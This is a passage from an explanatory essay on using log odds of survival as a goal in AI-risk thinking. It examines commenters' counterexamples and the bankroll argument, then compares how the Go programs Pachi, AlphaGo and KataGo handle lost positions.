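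Another commenter disagreed with most of the factual claims in Yudkowsky's post but liked this way of measuring. In the commenter's example, Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and the commenter at 20%. After a great success in alignment research, Yudkowsky's figure might fall to 98% and the commenter's to 10%. The chance of survival would rise by 1 percentage point for Yudkowsky and 10 for the commenter, so they would seem to disagree about how much the research achieved. Measured in bits, the gains are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 1.2.

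The same commenter gave a model in which the agreement is exact. In this model, people survive if the quality of alignment research passes some threshold, and that quality follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The log odds of survival equal the expected quality minus the threshold, divided by a constant, so raising the expected quality by one unit adds the same number of bits to the log odds wherever the threshold is.

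But this depends on the distribution. With a normal distribution, moving half a standard deviation closer to the threshold adds 1.2 bits if you started one standard deviation away and 2.9 bits if you started four away. Pessimists and optimists would then also disagree about how many bits the move adds.

### A gamble that average log odds gets wrong

Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so if each plan has one known chance of success, ranking the plans by log odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability. The two rankings can differ when someone is unsure what the chance is and averages over the possible values.

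A commenter on the post gave an example. One option is a coin flip between a 0.1% chance of survival and a 1% chance. The other is a 0.5% chance for certain. The coin flip is better, because its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.55%

But the coin flip's average log odds are (−9.96 − 6.63)/2 = −8.30, the same as a certain 0.32% chance. The certain 0.5% has log odds of −7.64, so someone who maximizes average log odds would turn down the coin flip and accept a lower chance of surviving.

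The commenter called this goal incoherent because it breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions of rationality acts as though maximizing expected utility. In their theory, only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, so a coin flip between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival is the same gamble as a flat 0.55% chance. If survival and extinction are the only outcomes, expected utility always rises with the chance of survival, as it did for the cautious card player.

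Under average log odds, those two descriptions count as different gambles. If nobody learns how the coin landed, the chance is 0.55%, with log odds of −7.50, and the coin flip ranks above the certain 0.5%. If somebody announces the result first, the average is −8.30 and the coin flip ranks below it, even though the announcement neither saves nor kills anyone.

A person with this goal might therefore give something up to avoid useful information. Say a research group has a 0.55% chance overall, and a test would reveal whether its real chance is 0.1% or 1%. If the test showed 0.1%, the group could change its plan and raise its chance to 0.15%. Taking the test increases its overall chance to 0.575%. But it lowers the average log odds from −7.50 to −8.00, so a group with this goal would refuse the test.

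Another commenter noticed that maximizing average log odds also removes a reason to prepare for being wrong. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that the situation is terrible, with survival at 0.1%, and a 10% chance that she has misjudged it and survival is at 30%. One project adds two bits only if the situation is terrible, and another adds one bit only if she has misjudged it. The first adds 1.8 bits on average and the second 0.1. Yet the first raises the overall chance of survival by 0.27 percentage points and the second by 1.6, because a bit adds far more probability at 30% than at 0.1%.

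Her mistake is to convert to log odds before working out the overall probability. The first project raises that probability from 3.09% to 3.36%, a gain of 0.12 bits in log odds. The second raises it from 3.09% to 4.70%, a gain of 0.63 bits, so it is better on both measures.

Yudkowsky may have meant only this. His post calls log odds the "measuring units" of dignity, and a commenter pointed out that a unit needn't be what a person maximizes. People count wealth in dollars, for example, without valuing every dollar equally.

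### The bankroll reply

According to one reply in the comments, people should maximize the probability of survival in the long run, but log odds can guide their actions in the short run, for the same reason that a gambler stakes only part of her bankroll. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling her stake and a 49% chance of losing it has a positive expected value. But if she stakes everything on ten such bets in a row, she has about a 1 in 840 chance of having any money left. To maximize the average logarithm of her money, she would stake 2% of it each time.

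The reply depends on three conditions. The person must expect many later chances to multiply her odds. She must not expect later chances to add a fixed amount to her probability of success, since a project that adds five percentage points from any starting position gives her no reason to protect the small chance she has now. And the gains must continue until the curve flattens near certainty.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a group starts with a 0.1% chance of success and chooses between two kinds of project each round. A safe project always doubles the group's odds, a gain of one bit. A risky project is equally likely to multiply the odds by five or divide them by five, an average gain of zero bits.

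| Rounds | Chance of survival with safe projects | Chance of survival with risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 17.7% |

With ten or twenty rounds, the group should choose the safe projects, which maximize average log odds. With one or five rounds, it has a better chance if it always chooses the risky project, because the safe projects don't have time to lift it out of the region where every chance is tiny. It does better to hope for a run of luck, like a gambler with good odds whose casino is about to close.

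Yudkowsky predicted in the post that people would find a handful of projects worth a few more bits, and then die. If he is right, humanity is nearer to the top of this table than the bottom, and the bankroll reply gives little reason to prefer average log odds. The reply makes more sense for someone who thinks many more gains are possible.

But anyone who is sure of many more gains should already be less pessimistic, as the commenter who raised the original objection also pointed out. If a group that starts at 0.1% in the table were certain to gain ten bits, its chance of survival today would already be 50.6%, because the starting figure is the chance it would have if it did no projects.

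### Changing the goal instead of the belief

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* kept log odds of survival as the goal. Another post on the same forum, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, offers a psychological reason for this goal. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing. They could try to change this tendency, which is hard, or persuade themselves that some plan will probably work. They could also replace the goal of survival, which they expect to miss, with the goal of improving the log odds, which they can achieve a little at a time.

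On this account, the new goal does less damage than the false belief. Beliefs are connected, so someone who talks herself into one hopeful claim about AI will start to make bad predictions about other claims. The experiments on imagined election victories give this some support. The damage from the new goal is easier to predict because it appears when she averages over uncertain chances. She can avoid it by working out the overall probability first.

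### Go programs in lost positions

Computer programs, like people, can do badly when every option looks hopeless. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually with 19 lines each way, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. White gets a few extra points, called *komi*, because Black moves first. For years, the strongest programs maximized their chance of winning and ignored the score, since a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. This made them play badly when they were far behind.

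*MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011) describes Pachi, a program that chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Pachi played out thousands of partly random games from the current position and preferred the moves that led to the most wins. In a lost position, it lost nearly all of these games whichever move it tried, and the few wins came mostly from chance.

If one move wins 50% of simulated games and another wins 55%, a thousand games with each will usually show which is better. If the figures are 0.50% and 0.55%, the second move still wins a tenth more often, but the program needs about 200 times as many games to be equally sure.

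With too few games, the program tends to pick the move its simulations overrate most. This is often a crude threat that works against the random replies in a simulation but that any real opponent can answer. Strong human players also begin far behind when they give a weaker opponent extra stones at the start, called a *handicap*. Baudiš says they play patiently and catch up as the opponent makes mistakes.

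Programs that were far ahead had the opposite problem. Almost every move won nearly all the simulated games, so the programs played carelessly and sometimes lost their lead.

Baudiš's remedy was to give Pachi extra points in its simulated games, though not in the real one, when it was losing. This lowered the target, so that Pachi won about half of the simulations and could tell good moves from bad ones again. The version that worked best added one point whenever the simulated win rate fell below 45% and took one away when the rate rose above 50%.

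This version won 54% of even games against an unmodified copy of itself with 3.6 minutes of thinking time per game, and 59% with 20 minutes. Against another program, GNU Go, its win rate rose only from 27% to 29%, which could have been chance. A version that set the target from the average simulated score won only 46% of its games against the unmodified copy.

The even games include positions where Pachi was ahead, so they don't show how much the change helped when it was losing. Games in which Pachi gave GNU Go a handicap are better evidence. Adjusting the target to the position also helped in those games, but a simpler schedule based only on the number of handicap stones did not.

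Baudiš let Pachi give itself at most 30 imaginary points, because with 100 its play would no longer have reflected the real game. Pachi also stopped using them once the game was 95% complete, so that it could resign if it had no way to catch up.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016, millions of people watched a much stronger program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, fall behind in a game against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had won the first three games of the five-game match, but in the fourth, Lee played a move it had not predicted, move 78 (WGBH, 2016).

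AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to WFDD, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, but the estimate "dived on move 87". Inverse noted that reporters at the match thought some of AlphaGo's moves looked more like errors than strategy. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves, according to the American Go E-Journal, but won the fifth game and took the match 4–1.

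AlphaGo also chose moves by their estimated chance of winning, so Baudiš's explanation fits its poor play after move 87, though one game isn't enough to confirm it. The explanation doesn't fit the mistake at move 79, when AlphaGo's estimate was still high and it lost the lead by misjudging the position.

### Adding the score back

KataGo, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, uses the score directly. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and then adds a smaller amount for the final margin:

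c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin in points, negative for a loss, and b is the width of the board. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to the margin it currently predicts. The constant c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 for most of the training. The arctangent flattens out in both directions, so the program gains from picking up likely points near the predicted result but gains little from pursuing an enormous margin.

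With c at 0.4 on a full-sized board, one certain extra point near the predicted margin is worth as much as raising the chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points. Good and bad moves often differ by more than that in a close game, so the choice between them depends mainly on the chance of winning, but in a nearly lost game they differ by less and the choice depends mainly on the score.

The score also helped KataGo learn. A single win or loss at the end of a long game reveals little about what went wrong, so Wu also trained the program to predict the final margin and who would own each point on the board. When he removed these extra predictions, the program needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

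These results support giving a losing player a more fine-grained goal than winning, but they don't show that the goal should be log odds. If a program wins one simulated game in a thousand with one move and two in a thousand with another, the difference is about one bit in log odds, but it is still probably luck. The score helps because the program can measure it even when it can't measure the chance of winning. For people working on AI risk, the closest equivalent would be a result they can check, such as whether a safety method works on current systems.

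Counting the score can also lead a player away from her only out. Suppose a player expects to lose by 20 points. She can play safely and lose by 12, or attack a large group of stones, winning by 10 if the attack works and losing by 40 if it fails. If she cares only about winning, she should attack, however small the chance that it works. Under KataGo's formula, she should attack only if that chance is above about 12.5%.
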